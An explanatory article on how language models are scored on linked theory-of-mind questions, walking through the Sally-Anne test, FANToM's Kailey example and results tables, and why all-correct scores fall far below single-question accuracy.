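# Why language models answer single theory-of-mind questions correctly and fail linked sets of them

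## What are linked theory-of-mind questions, and how are they scored together?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want or intend, and to keep that separate from what you know yourself. The phrase comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then used the idea to study children. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have adapted the children's tests, first for question-answering programs and then for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

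Linked theory-of-mind questions are questions about one scene whose correct answers depend on the same facts about who knows what. A language model may answer one correctly and get the next one wrong, which an average over single questions does not show. Researchers therefore count how often a model gets the whole group right.

Psychologists do not agree on what to call the ability. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), a lexicon by several dozen researchers, recommends calling the ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for the narrower practice of using everyday psychological rules of thumb to think about minds. Most work on language models still uses "theory of mind" in the older, broader sense.

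### The false-belief test

The best-known test is a story about a marble. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted it out with two dolls for 61 children, using a method that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years earlier. Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally has a false belief, one that no longer matches the facts of the story. If she had stayed and watched, she would have had a true belief, and the right answer would have been the box.

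The experimenter also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. These two control questions rule out the possibility that a child who points to the basket may simply have missed the move. So the test was a set of linked questions from the start, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues drew conclusions from the belief answer only if the child got the other two right.

Every child answered the two control questions correctly on both trials. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right both times, while 16 of 20 autistic children were wrong both times. All 16 pointed to where the marble really was, even on the second trial, when it was in the experimenter's pocket. The autistic group averaged about 73% correct across the three questions, but only 20% of the group got all three right.

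Psychologists also ask what one person believes about another person's beliefs. The order of belief is the number of minds nested in a question. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as a second-order one.

The standard second-order story, published by Perner and Wimmer in 1985, is about an ice-cream van. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) retells it. Mary and John meet an ice-cream man in the park, who says he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John he is moving to the church. On the way there, he meets Mary and tells her too. The question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer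 is the park, because John does not know that Mary has heard about the move. He has a false belief about what Mary believes, even though her own belief is true. Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer this question, a couple of years after most children can answer the one about Sally's marble.

### What the respondent already knows

A child watching the dolls sees everything, including what Sally misses. A language model is in the same position because it receives the full text with each question, including whatever happened while a character was out of the room. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) call the model an omniscient observer for this reason. The typical error is to give a true answer that the character could not know.

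*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020) concludes that most of the classic tests do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. The review gives two conditions that a valid test should meet. One of them, "non-merging", is that the respondent's own knowledge must differ from the character's. Kim and colleagues illustrate this condition with a television remote. If two people both believe the remote is on the sofa, and one is asked where the other thinks it is, "on the sofa" could be a report of either belief.

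Quesque and Rossetti's other condition is "mentalizing", used here in a stricter sense to mean that no simpler process can explain success. Someone who sees laughter and says "joy" may only be distinguishing one kind of face from another. The meta-analysis *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judge false-belief tests to qualify.

Language models may answer by a simpler process, word matching. Written stories are condensed, and a narrator may mention that a character did not see an object being moved and so does not know where it is. A model can use that remark to answer without reasoning about what the character saw. Kim and colleagues used conversations instead of narrated stories partly to avoid such remarks. They also made the wrong answers to their belief questions share more words with the text than the right ones do, so that a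 model relying on word matching would tend to answer incorrectly.

### A worked example: Kailey and the golden retriever

FANToM, a benchmark (a fixed collection of test questions) that Kim and colleagues built, includes a conversation between Kailey, Linda, David and Sally. Kailey steps out for a coffee. The others keep talking about Linda's new dog and mention that it is a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. The people in these conversations have only just met, so Kailey has no other way of knowing the breed.

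Kim and colleagues start from a factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and build six types of theory-of-mind question on it. The last column below shows the answers expected from a model that overlooks Kailey's absence.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer if one overlooks the absence |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words) | Kailey does not know the breed | A golden retriever |
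| The same question, with two answers to choose from | Kailey does not know the breed | Kailey believes it is a golden retriever |
| Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally | All four |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally | All four |
| Does Kailey know the correct answer to the question about the breed? | No | Yes |
| Does Kailey know that Linda has a golden retriever? | No | Yes |

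Two yes/no questions cover each person in the conversation, so there are eight for four speakers. With the two lists and the two belief questions, the full set requires twelve answers.

"Who can answer this?" takes one more step than "who knows this?" because the model has to find the breed in the conversation before it can work out who heard it, whereas the second question supplies the breed. The questions otherwise require the same reasoning. Linda, David and Sally were there when the breed came up and Kailey was not, and anyone who understands that can fill in the whole middle column.

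The answers in the right-hand column are also consistent with each other, since a single mistake about Kailey would produce them all. Models often gave a mixture of answers from the two columns instead. Kim and colleagues call this illusory theory of mind, where a model passes some questions but fails others that need the same reasoning.

The example also gives a reason not to trust individual questions. A model that says "yes" about everybody gets six of the eight yes/no questions right. Because David and the model both know the breed, a correct "yes" about David fails the non-merging condition. Only the answers about Kailey show whether the model distinguishes what it has read from what the character has heard.

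### Four ways in which questions can be linked

The Kailey questions test the same fact in different formats. Because the scene stays the same, this is the tightest link of all. If a model says that Kailey does not know the breed and then lists Kailey among those who do, one of the two answers must be wrong. ToMChallenges, another benchmark from 2023, also tests this kind of link. According to Chen and colleagues, it has six differently worded questions for each order of belief in a story, in formats ranging from tightly constrained to open-ended.

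Questions can also be linked by nesting one belief inside another. *Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asks five questions about every story. The first is about where an object really is (order zero), and each later question adds another character's belief, up to the fourth order. A third-order question is "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?" He and colleagues argue that a model can reason correctly about the higher orders only if it can reason about the lower ones. But the link is weaker than it seems, because where John thinks Mary will go does not depend on where she really means to go. A right answer about John therefore does not contradict a wrong one about Mary. Both questions do require keeping track of who heard what, and when.

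Another link is between a belief and the action that follows from it. Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, so she will look there if she wants it. The classic test relies on this link. "Where will Sally look?" is a question about her action, and psychologists use the answer to judge what the test-taker thinks she believes. Some newer benchmarks separate questions about belief from questions about action. According to Chen and colleagues, some BigToM questions require the model to infer a character's belief from what the character perceived, while others require it to infer the character's action from the same perceptions without being told the belief. T4D ("Thinking for Doing") uses existing false-belief stories but requires the model to choose an action instead of naming a mental state.

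Finally, researchers can put the same question to matched versions of a story. Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote three versions of a tale about milk. In all of them Anne and Sally are in the kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. In the true-belief version Sally stays and watches. In the false-belief version she leaves before the move. In the third she leaves, Anne moves the milk and goes out, and Sally comes back in and sees where it is, which Anne does not know. (Containers in these stories are transparent, so anyone who enters a room sees what is where.)

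| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

A program that always names the first location would get both belief questions right in the false-belief version and both wrong in the true-belief version. The true-belief version is a poor test on its own, because Sally knows exactly what the reader knows, but it is useful alongside the false-belief version because a program that answers this way would fail it.

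Nematzadeh and colleagues found a case of this kind some years before today's chatbots, while testing small neural networks they had trained on 10,000 examples. One of them, the end-to-end memory network, often answered the second-order question correctly but hovered around 50% on the first-order question in the two false-belief versions, although people find the second-order question harder. The second-order answer is "fridge" in both of those versions, so the network could get it right without telling them apart. The first-order answer differs between the two, though the stories look much alike. The researchers suspected that this difference explained the low scores, so they altered the data to make the first-order answers the same as well, which is incorrect. The network's median accuracy then rose to nearly 100% in every condition. It could learn to tell two of the three versions apart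 but not all three.

### Scores for single questions and for whole sets

Single-question accuracy is the share of questions of one type that a model answers correctly, regardless of its other answers. The all-correct score is the share of question sets in which the model answers every question correctly. If *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a set of *n* questions scores *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ, so one wrong answer reduces the set's score to zero.

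Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel introduced this kind of scoring in 2019 with ToMi, a benchmark they published as an improvement on the milk stories. Every ToMi story comes with every type of question (reality, memory, and first- and second-order beliefs for each character), and a story counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. In *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) call this score joint accuracy and quote its inventors, who chose it because it "is not inflated by easy-to-answer memory and reality questions". The figures from the marble experiment, 73% against 20%, are an example of that inflation.

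He et al. adapted the idea to nested beliefs. Under their joint accuracy, an answer counts only if all the lower-order questions about the same story are also answered correctly. For order *k*, a story scores *r*₀ × *r*₁ × … × *r*ₖ, where each *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right about the object's real place and the first-order belief, wrong at the second order, and right again at the third. Ordinary accuracy counts three of the four answers as correct. Joint accuracy counts only the first two, because the second-order error also rules out the third-order answer. At the highest order in the story, joint accuracy equals the all-correct score.

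Consistency is agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are correct. Kim and colleagues measure it for each character, across the "who can answer this?" and "who knows this?" questions. A model that puts Kailey on both lists and says "yes" both times is consistent about Kailey, even though all four answers are wrong.

An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. Two models read ten scenes like Kailey's and answer four questions about each. Model A gets eight scenes entirely right, and in the other two it treats the absent person as present in all four answers. Model B gets exactly one question wrong in each of eight scenes, missing each type of question twice, and gets the other two scenes entirely right.

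| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief question | 80% | 80% |
| "Who can answer this?" | 80% | 80% |
| "Who knows this?" | 80% | 80% |
| Yes/no about the absent person | 80% | 80% |
| All-correct score | 80% | 20% |
| Consistency (all four answers agree) | 100% | 20% |

Single-question scores don't distinguish these two models. Model A got every question wrong in two scenes, which suggests that it missed the moment when somebody left the room. Model B's errors are harder to interpret. It may not consistently track who knows what, or it may do so but occasionally make mistakes with a list or a question's wording. Its all-correct score is 20% under either explanation.

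## What happens when every question about one missed piece of information must be right?

In 2023 Kim and colleagues gave FANToM to thirteen language models, and the results looked more like Model B's than Model A's. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, chose the correct description of a character's belief from two options 73.3% of the time, but it answered every question about the same piece of information correctly in only 12.3% of question sets. Students scored 93.8% and 87.5% on the same two measures. The finding comes from this study, though the models it tested are long out of date and the models of 2026 score far higher.

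### How the conversations and questions were made

FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the conversations from templates. Each one starts with two or three people chatting about a topic such as pets or retirement. As the subject changes, people leave and come back, with up to five present at once. They announce when they leave or return, using excuses that the researchers drew from a list of 64, such as a coffee or an expiring parking meter.

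Whenever someone joined or rejoined the conversation, the researchers had GPT-4 identify what the others had said earlier and not mentioned since. GPT-4 then wrote three factual questions about this information and answered each one twice, once from the part the person had missed and once from the part they had heard. The two answers became the options in the belief question. For example, "Linda has a golden retriever" became the wrong option, "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", and the correct option was "Kailey does not know the breed". The wrong option shares more words with the text by design.

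Sometimes the right option is a mistaken belief rather than an admission of ignorance. In one conversation, Gina is away while Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that she likes upbeat, energetic songs when she exercises. The model is asked what Gina believes kept Anna motivated, and the correct choice in the answer key is the music. To choose it, the model has to attribute a mistaken guess to Gina as well as notice that she missed something.

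Three crowdworkers read each conversation to check that it made sense. Workers also checked the answers to the two-choice belief questions, and Kim and colleagues threw out the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. Models then saw either a short or a full version of each conversation. The short version contains only the part where somebody leaves and returns, about 14 turns on average. The full version is about 25 turns.

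### All and All*

FANToM has two scores that require every answer in a set to be right. The All* score requires correct answers to all six types of question about one piece of information. The All score leaves out the belief question that models answer in their own words.

That question is the hardest to mark. The researchers used software that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. An answer counted as right if it was closer to the correct option than to the wrong one. A list of names counted as right only if it included everyone who knew and no one else.

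The human scores come from eleven computer science graduate students, who together answered 32 question sets with no more instructions than the models got. They did not write free responses, so All is the only measure with a human score. They also skipped the yes/no questions, which made a correct All score somewhat easier for them to get than for a model.

### Results on the short conversations

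The table gives percentages for some of the models. "Chain of thought" means the researchers added "let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the model wrote out some reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning is extra training, here on FANToM itself.

| | Belief, two choices | List: who can answer? | List: who knows? | All | All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 | – |
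| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), chain of thought | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 43.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT, chain of thought | 58.5 | 45.5 | 36.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-003) | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 | 26.5 |

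Without chain of thought or fine-tuning, every model except this version of GPT-4 scored below 1% on All. GPT-4's score is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues also report results dated October for the same version, in which it scored 4.1% on All, or 14.8% with chain of thought.

The students got two belief questions wrong and three of each of the two kinds of list question. All eight mistakes fell in the same four sets, so when students misjudged a scene, they tended to misjudge it throughout. GPT-4's mistakes were more scattered. It answered all the "who can answer this?" questions correctly, both the list and the yes/no versions, in 28.6% of sets, but in more than half of those sets it got something else wrong. With chain of thought, it answered all of these questions correctly in 40.2% of sets, and in about two-thirds of those it got everything else right too. Writing out the reasoning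 therefore raised the individual scores and also made GPT-4's correct answers more likely to occur together.

Kim and colleagues stress that models did much better on the two-choice belief question than on the lists, which the researchers regard as prerequisites for it. They are right that you have to know whether Kailey heard about the breed before you can say what she believes about it, but the lists also require a judgement about everyone else. A model that leaves David off the list by mistake may still be right about Kailey. InstructGPT also didn't follow the pattern. It named the right people in 56.3% of its "who can answer this?" lists, better than GPT-4, but chose the right belief only 17.7% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%.

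### Full conversations

Every GPT-4 score in the table fell when the model had to read the whole conversation. In the June results, the two-choice belief score fell from 73.3% to 65.9%, and the All score fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. With chain of thought, the All score fell from 26.6% to 15.4%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of finding the relevant passage. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 answered the plain factual questions almost as well as before. Its score on those, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell only from 62.9 to 61.0. It could still find the dog's breed, but perhaps it had more trouble working out who was in the room when the breed came up, since a longer conversation has more arrivals and departures to track.

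### Training a model on the test

The researchers also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small open model from Google, on FANToM conversations about some topics and tested it on conversations about others. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than chance on the two-choice belief question. Afterwards it scored 93.4% on that question, about the same as the students, but its All score was 53.7%.

They describe its scores on individual question types as comparable with human ones. This is true of the belief question, but its list scores, 78.7% and 75.0%, were well below the students' 90.6%. The model also failed differently from GPT-4. It got all the "who knows this?" questions right, both lists and yes/no, in 54.4% of sets. In nearly all of those sets, it also got everything else that All covers right. Most of the loss came from requiring correct answers to both the list and the yes/no questions on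 the same point. Adding the free-response belief question then halved the score to 26.5%.

A fine-tuned version of another model, InstructGPT curie, scored about 92 out of 100 on both kinds of yes/no question. On the list questions, which ask about the same people and the same information, it scored only 4.4% and 5.9%, and it did not get a single full set right. What it had learned about answering "yes" or "no" for each person did not carry over to naming the people who knew, so a model's score in one format can be a poor guide to its score in another.

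### Which mistakes the models made

When models wrote lists, they more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did. This is the typical error of an omniscient observer. On yes/no questions, the balance shifted toward denying that someone knew something they had heard. A model with both habits might wrongly list Kailey among the people who know the breed, then say that David, who was there the whole time, does not know it. In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, an account for general readers, the study's first author notes that even the errors are inconsistent (Kim, 2023).

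Chain of thought mainly made models less likely to say that someone knew information they had missed. When listing who knew the information, models included fewer people who didn't, but most models also left out more people who did. On yes/no questions, wrong "yes" answers became rarer, while wrong "no" answers fell for only some models. Kim and colleagues conclude that chain of thought improves reasoning specifically about people who lack the information, but the same pattern would also appear if models simply became more reluctant to say that anyone knows anything.

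The gains also varied by question type. GPT-4's "who knows this?" lists improved by 27 percentage points, but its free-response belief answers only rose from 65.3% to 66.7%. ChatGPT improved on one kind of list and got worse on the other, while InstructGPT showed the reverse pattern. It's hard to see how a better grasp of who heard what could have raised one list score and lowered the other.

Models sometimes scored lower on questions that require more reasoning. On yes/no questions, they did worse on "can David answer this?" than on "does David know this?", which takes one fewer step. GPT-4 scored 85.9 on the first and 90.3 on the second, while ChatGPT scored 64.2 and 73.2. List questions showed no such pattern, which Kim and colleagues suggest may be because the models found them too hard.

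Nesting one belief inside another did not make the free-response question harder. ChatGPT answered 21.2% correctly when asked what Kailey believes and 31.1% when asked what somebody else thinks Kailey believes. GPT-4 answered 63.8% and 66.7% correctly. Among the nested questions, most models did slightly better when the belief led back to the person it started from (what Linda thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog) than when it involved a third person (what David thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog). GPT-4 was an exception in the June results.

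### One character at a time

A full question set covers everyone in the conversation, so a single mistake about a bystander fails the whole set. Kim and colleagues therefore also reported "All for each character", the share of characters about whom a model answered every type of question correctly. They reported a consistency score as well, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

| | All for each character | With chain of thought | Consistency | With chain of thought |
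|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June) | 53.2 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4 (October) | 48.7 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 31.5 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-003) | 33.1 | 35.2 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 27.8 | 26.9 | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 27.1 | 15.2 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 10.7 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 27.4 |

These scores are much higher than those for whole sets. GPT-4 answered every question about a character correctly for 53.2% of characters, but it got 8.2% of sets right on All*.

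The table also separates contradictions from consistent errors. GPT-4 gave contradictory answers about 33.2% of characters. For another 13.6%, its answers were consistent but at least one was wrong. About seven in ten of its failures therefore involved a contradiction. For the other models, without chain of thought, the share ranged from two-thirds to nine-tenths. If the models had only missed the moment when Kailey left, we would expect far more failures with consistent answers.

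Chain of thought raised both scores for four of the seven entries and lowered both for ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama-2. Llama-2's scores fell the most, leaving it with consistent answers about fewer than a quarter of the characters. A model that reasons separately before each answer may reason differently each time, and this test does not carry its conclusions from one question to the next.

### Kim and colleagues' interpretation

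Kim and colleagues interpret some of the models' successes as illusory theory of mind. They go further and write that the capacity "has not yet emerged in any manner" and that models rely mainly on word correlations. They think earlier successes on the classic psychological tests may have occurred because those tests were in the models' training data.

The evidence for word matching comes from comparing scores on factual questions and free-response belief questions, which share much of their wording. InstructGPT did better than Llama-2 and Mistral on the factual questions but worse on the belief questions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest factual score, 77.6, but answered only 29.3% of the free-response belief questions correctly. These models seem to have found the relevant passage and repeated it, whether or not the character had heard it.

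This reading is reasonable, but FANToM's belief questions cannot establish it. The wrong option shares more words with the text, but it is also the answer a model would give if it overlooked the character's absence. Either matching words or overlooking the absence would push a score below 50%. Word matching is also a poor explanation for the mistakes on yes/no questions, where models said that people who had taken part in the discussion did not know what was discussed.

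"In any manner" also seems too strong. With chain of thought, GPT-4 correctly answered every question covered by the All score in about a quarter of the sets. Guessing would almost never achieve this, because each set includes two lists and several yes/no questions. The results are better evidence that the models were unreliable than that they had no relevant ability.

### Do other benchmarks show the same drop?

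Scores fell on two benchmarks from 2024 that used similar scoring. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, with an English translation, covering eight kinds of psychological test. It compared ten models with 20 graduate students, who took the Chinese version. When a story counted only if every question about it was answered correctly, the students' score dropped from 85.4% to 71.8%. The best model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, dropped from 75.3% to 55.6%, and all the other models lost more points. The gap between the students and the best model grew from 10.1 points to 16.2.

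Most of these stories come with questions about different aspects of a situation, such as what someone feels and why, so a mix of right and wrong answers isn't necessarily contradictory. The 100 false-belief stories are closer to FANToM. Each has six questions and involves either an object that somebody has moved or a container with unexpected contents. The last two columns below convert the published percentages for the Chinese version into counts.

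| | Single questions right | Whole stories right | Wrong answers (of 600) | Stories with a wrong answer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 86.8% | 59.0% | 79 | 41 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 86.3% | 27.0% | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 90.8% | 59.0% | 55 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 61.2% | 1.0% | 233 | 99 |

The students and the June version of GPT-4 made almost the same number of mistakes, but the students' were concentrated in 41 stories, while GPT-4's were spread across 73. GPT-4's errors followed a pattern. It got every first-order question about a moved object right, but the figures imply that at least 49 of the 50 stories about a container's contents contained an error, typically one wrong answer out of six. This suggests that it regularly got a particular kind of question wrong.

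By November the newer GPT-4 got exactly as many whole stories right on this task as the students did. Chen, Wu and colleagues think models do well here because the stories follow a fixed template and resemble well-known tests that the models have probably seen in training. Scoring whole stories instead of single questions also lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount on stories about social blunders, to 47.1% for the students and 46.4% for the newer GPT-4. The overall gap grew because of other tasks. On stories about unexpected emotional reactions, for example, the students fell from 89.3% to 74.0% and GPT-4 from 76.7% to 45.0%.

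*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest scores. It uses 395 real conversations in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. After each round, a model has to say how each person ranks the three items (desire), how each thinks the other ranks them (belief), and what each is trying to achieve with a remark (intention). The benchmark's own "All" score requires all three to be right. GPT-4 with chain of thought got 63.3% on desire and 58.2% on belief, but 2.8% on All. The best model on All, Claude 2.1 with chain of thought, got 3.7%. People got 91.1% on both desire and belief, and 43.8% on All.

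Much of this fall comes from the difficulty of identifying intentions and has little to do with contradictions. A remark can have several of nine possible intentions, and a model must name all of them and no others. Even people struggle with this, and their own score more than halved. Knowing what someone wants also doesn't tell you whether a remark is meant to build rapport or to appeal to fairness.

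Chan and colleagues use a more informative measure: the share of conversations in which a model answers the same kind of question correctly in every round. For questions about desire, people did this in 75.4% of conversations and GPT-4 with chain of thought in 17.7%. For questions about belief, the figures were 75.4% and 14.2%. The conversations average about six rounds, and new remarks can change what a person seems to prefer, so a model has to keep updating its account of both speakers.

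When one prompt asked for someone's highest, middle and lowest preference together, GPT-4 got all three right 62.8% of the time. When each preference had a separate prompt, it got all three right 40.0% of the time. In some of the failures, it correctly named water as the highest preference and food as the lowest, but said the conversation gave no information about the middle one, even though firewood was the only item left.

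## How much of the drop comes from the scoring and the test?

An all-correct score can't exceed the score on the hardest question in the set, and it is usually lower. The scoring rule therefore explains some of GPT-4's drop from 73.3% on FANToM's two-choice belief question to 12.3% on its all-correct score, "All". The answer key, the marking software and the comparison with humans also affect the size of the gap.

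### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose a model answers each of six questions about a scene correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would then get all six right 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. With twelve answers, as in the Kailey example, it would get them all right 28% of the time. To pass 87.5% of twelve-answer sets, a model would have to get about 98.9% of individual answers right.

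Errors don't have to be independent, though. If all the model's mistakes fall in the same scenes, it fails only 10% of scenes and its all-correct score is 90%. If no two mistakes ever fall in the same scene, each question spoils a different 10% of scenes, which leaves 40%. For *k* questions with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the limits are:

- **highest possible score:** the smallest of the accuracies
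- **lowest possible score:** *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ − (*k* − 1), or zero if that is negative

These limits, called Fréchet bounds, hold for any pattern of errors. The invented Models A and B both scored 80% on each of four questions. Model A's all-correct score of 80% is the highest possible for a model with those scores, and Model B's 20% is the lowest. Independent errors would have given 41%.

### FANToM's scores against these limits

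Kim and colleagues did not compare their results with these limits, but they published enough figures for a rough calculation. To pass a set on All, a model must correctly answer the two-choice belief questions, every "who can answer this?" question, and every "who knows this?" question. The last two groups each include a question that asks for a list of people and a yes/no question about each person. The table shows percentages for the short conversations.

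| | Belief | All "who can answer?" | All "who knows?" | Product | Observed All | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 80.6 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 40.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 28.4 | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| Students | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 77.0 | 87.5 | 90.6 |

All four observed scores are higher than the product, so the errors coincided more often than independent errors would. GPT-4's score is 28% of the way from the product to the highest possible score, or 37% with chain of thought. The students' score is 77% of the way, and the fine-tuned model's is 97%. The fine-tuned model's errors on the three groups fell almost entirely on the same sets, so its All score is low because it failed many sets, with very little of the drop due to scattered errors.

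The same figures give a rough idea of where the points went between the belief score and the All score.

| Points lost | Hardest list question is harder than the belief question | Yes/no answers must be right too | Failures fall in different sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 36.9 | 7.8 | 16.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 29.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 54.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 18.4 | 20.6 | 0.7 | 39.7 |

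More than half of GPT-4's drop was already visible in its single-question scores. It got only 36.4% of its "who knows this?" lists right, so it could have passed at most 36.4% of sets. GPT-4 still failed to answer linked questions, since it must often have chosen the right belief and then written a wrong list. But comparing 73.3% with 12.3% makes the effect of combining answers look larger than it was. For the fine-tuned model, the largest loss came from sets where it wrote a correct list and then got a yes/no question on the same point wrong.

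These calculations are rough, partly because some sets are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if a model answers every question separately. For example, a model might always pass all three groups of questions in the easier half of the sets, and pass each group 50% of the time, independently, in the other half. It would then pass each group 75% of the time overall. The product of those three rates is 42%, but the model would pass 56% of whole sets. An All score above the product is therefore weak evidence that a model uses one consistent picture of the scene for all its answers.

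The belief score also counts individual questions, and FANToM has about two of these per set (1,415 two-choice belief questions for 703 factual questions). If GPT-4's two belief answers were independent, the product of its scores would fall from 6.1% to 4.5%. The other two columns already count a group of answers as correct only if every answer in it is correct. A baseline that treated every answer as independent might be much lower, but the published yes/no results can't simply be multiplied together because they use F1, a measure that combines two kinds of error.

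Later models give similar results. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested several on 64 FANToM conversations. They did not publish a separate belief score, but the full product can be no higher than the product of the other two scores. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the two-score product is 29.9%, the observed All score was 37.9%, and the highest possible All score was 48.1%. For GPT-4o without chain of thought, the same figures are 10.9%, 11.1% and 32.7%.

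### Conversations in which nobody missed anything

FANToM also has a control task, with conversations in which everyone heard the information. A model that always answers as if everyone knows everything should do well on it. In the results Kim and colleagues list in the project's online repository, models from 2024 score much higher on this task than on the original one, but their All scores are still low.

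| | Belief, two choices | List: who can answer? | All "who can answer?" | All "who knows?" | All, control task | All, original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5 | 87.3 | 33.6 | 61.1 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.6 | 62.4 | 23.1 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.3 | 85.6 | 5.7 | 73.4 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Claude 3 Opus correctly listed everyone who could answer the factual question in 85.6% of sets, but it got all the "who can answer this?" questions right, including the yes/no ones, in only 5.7%. So it must often have listed David among the people who could answer and then failed to say "yes" when asked about him. Nobody was absent from these conversations, so overlooking an absence can't explain the errors. Either the model avoided saying that someone knew an answer unless the conversation showed them giving it, or the marking software did not recognise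 its replies.

(The repository also gives GPT-4o 45.5% on All and 17.5% on the "who can answer this?" group for this task. Both figures can't be right if they cover the same sets, because All includes that group.)

The control results partly support *Mind Your Theory* (2024), which argues that FANToM and Hi-ToM are difficult mainly because they require complex reasoning rather than theory of mind. Models failed most sets even when everyone knew the same things. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because when someone had missed something, Llama 3's score fell from 23.2% to 0.5% and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 18.4% to 1.6%. An All score reflects both how well a model handles missed information and how reliably it answers a dozen questions in different formats.

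### How firm is the human score?

The students passed 28 of 32 sets, or 87.5%. With so few sets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 72% to 95% (Wilson method). The real uncertainty may be larger, since eleven volunteers answered about three sets each and one careless student could have failed several. The best model in one 2026 rerun of FANToM scored 67.4%, only about 4.5 points below the bottom of this range.

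The students also skipped the yes/no questions, which average nearly eight per set in FANToM. Kim and colleagues left them out because someone who has just listed the people who know something has, in effect, already answered them. That is reasonable, but people still make careless mistakes. If the students had got 1% of the yes/no questions wrong, independently of their other mistakes, their score would have fallen from 87.5% to about 81%, and with 2% wrong it would have fallen to about 75%.

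A fairer comparison would score the models on only the two-choice belief question and the two lists, as the students were scored. Kim and colleagues don't report that score, but it can't be lower than the All score, which requires the same answers and more. It also can't be higher than the model's lowest score on any of the three.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 12.3 | 36.4 |
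| GPT-4, chain of thought | 26.6 | 51.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.7 | 75.0 |
| Students (observed) | 87.5 | 87.5 |

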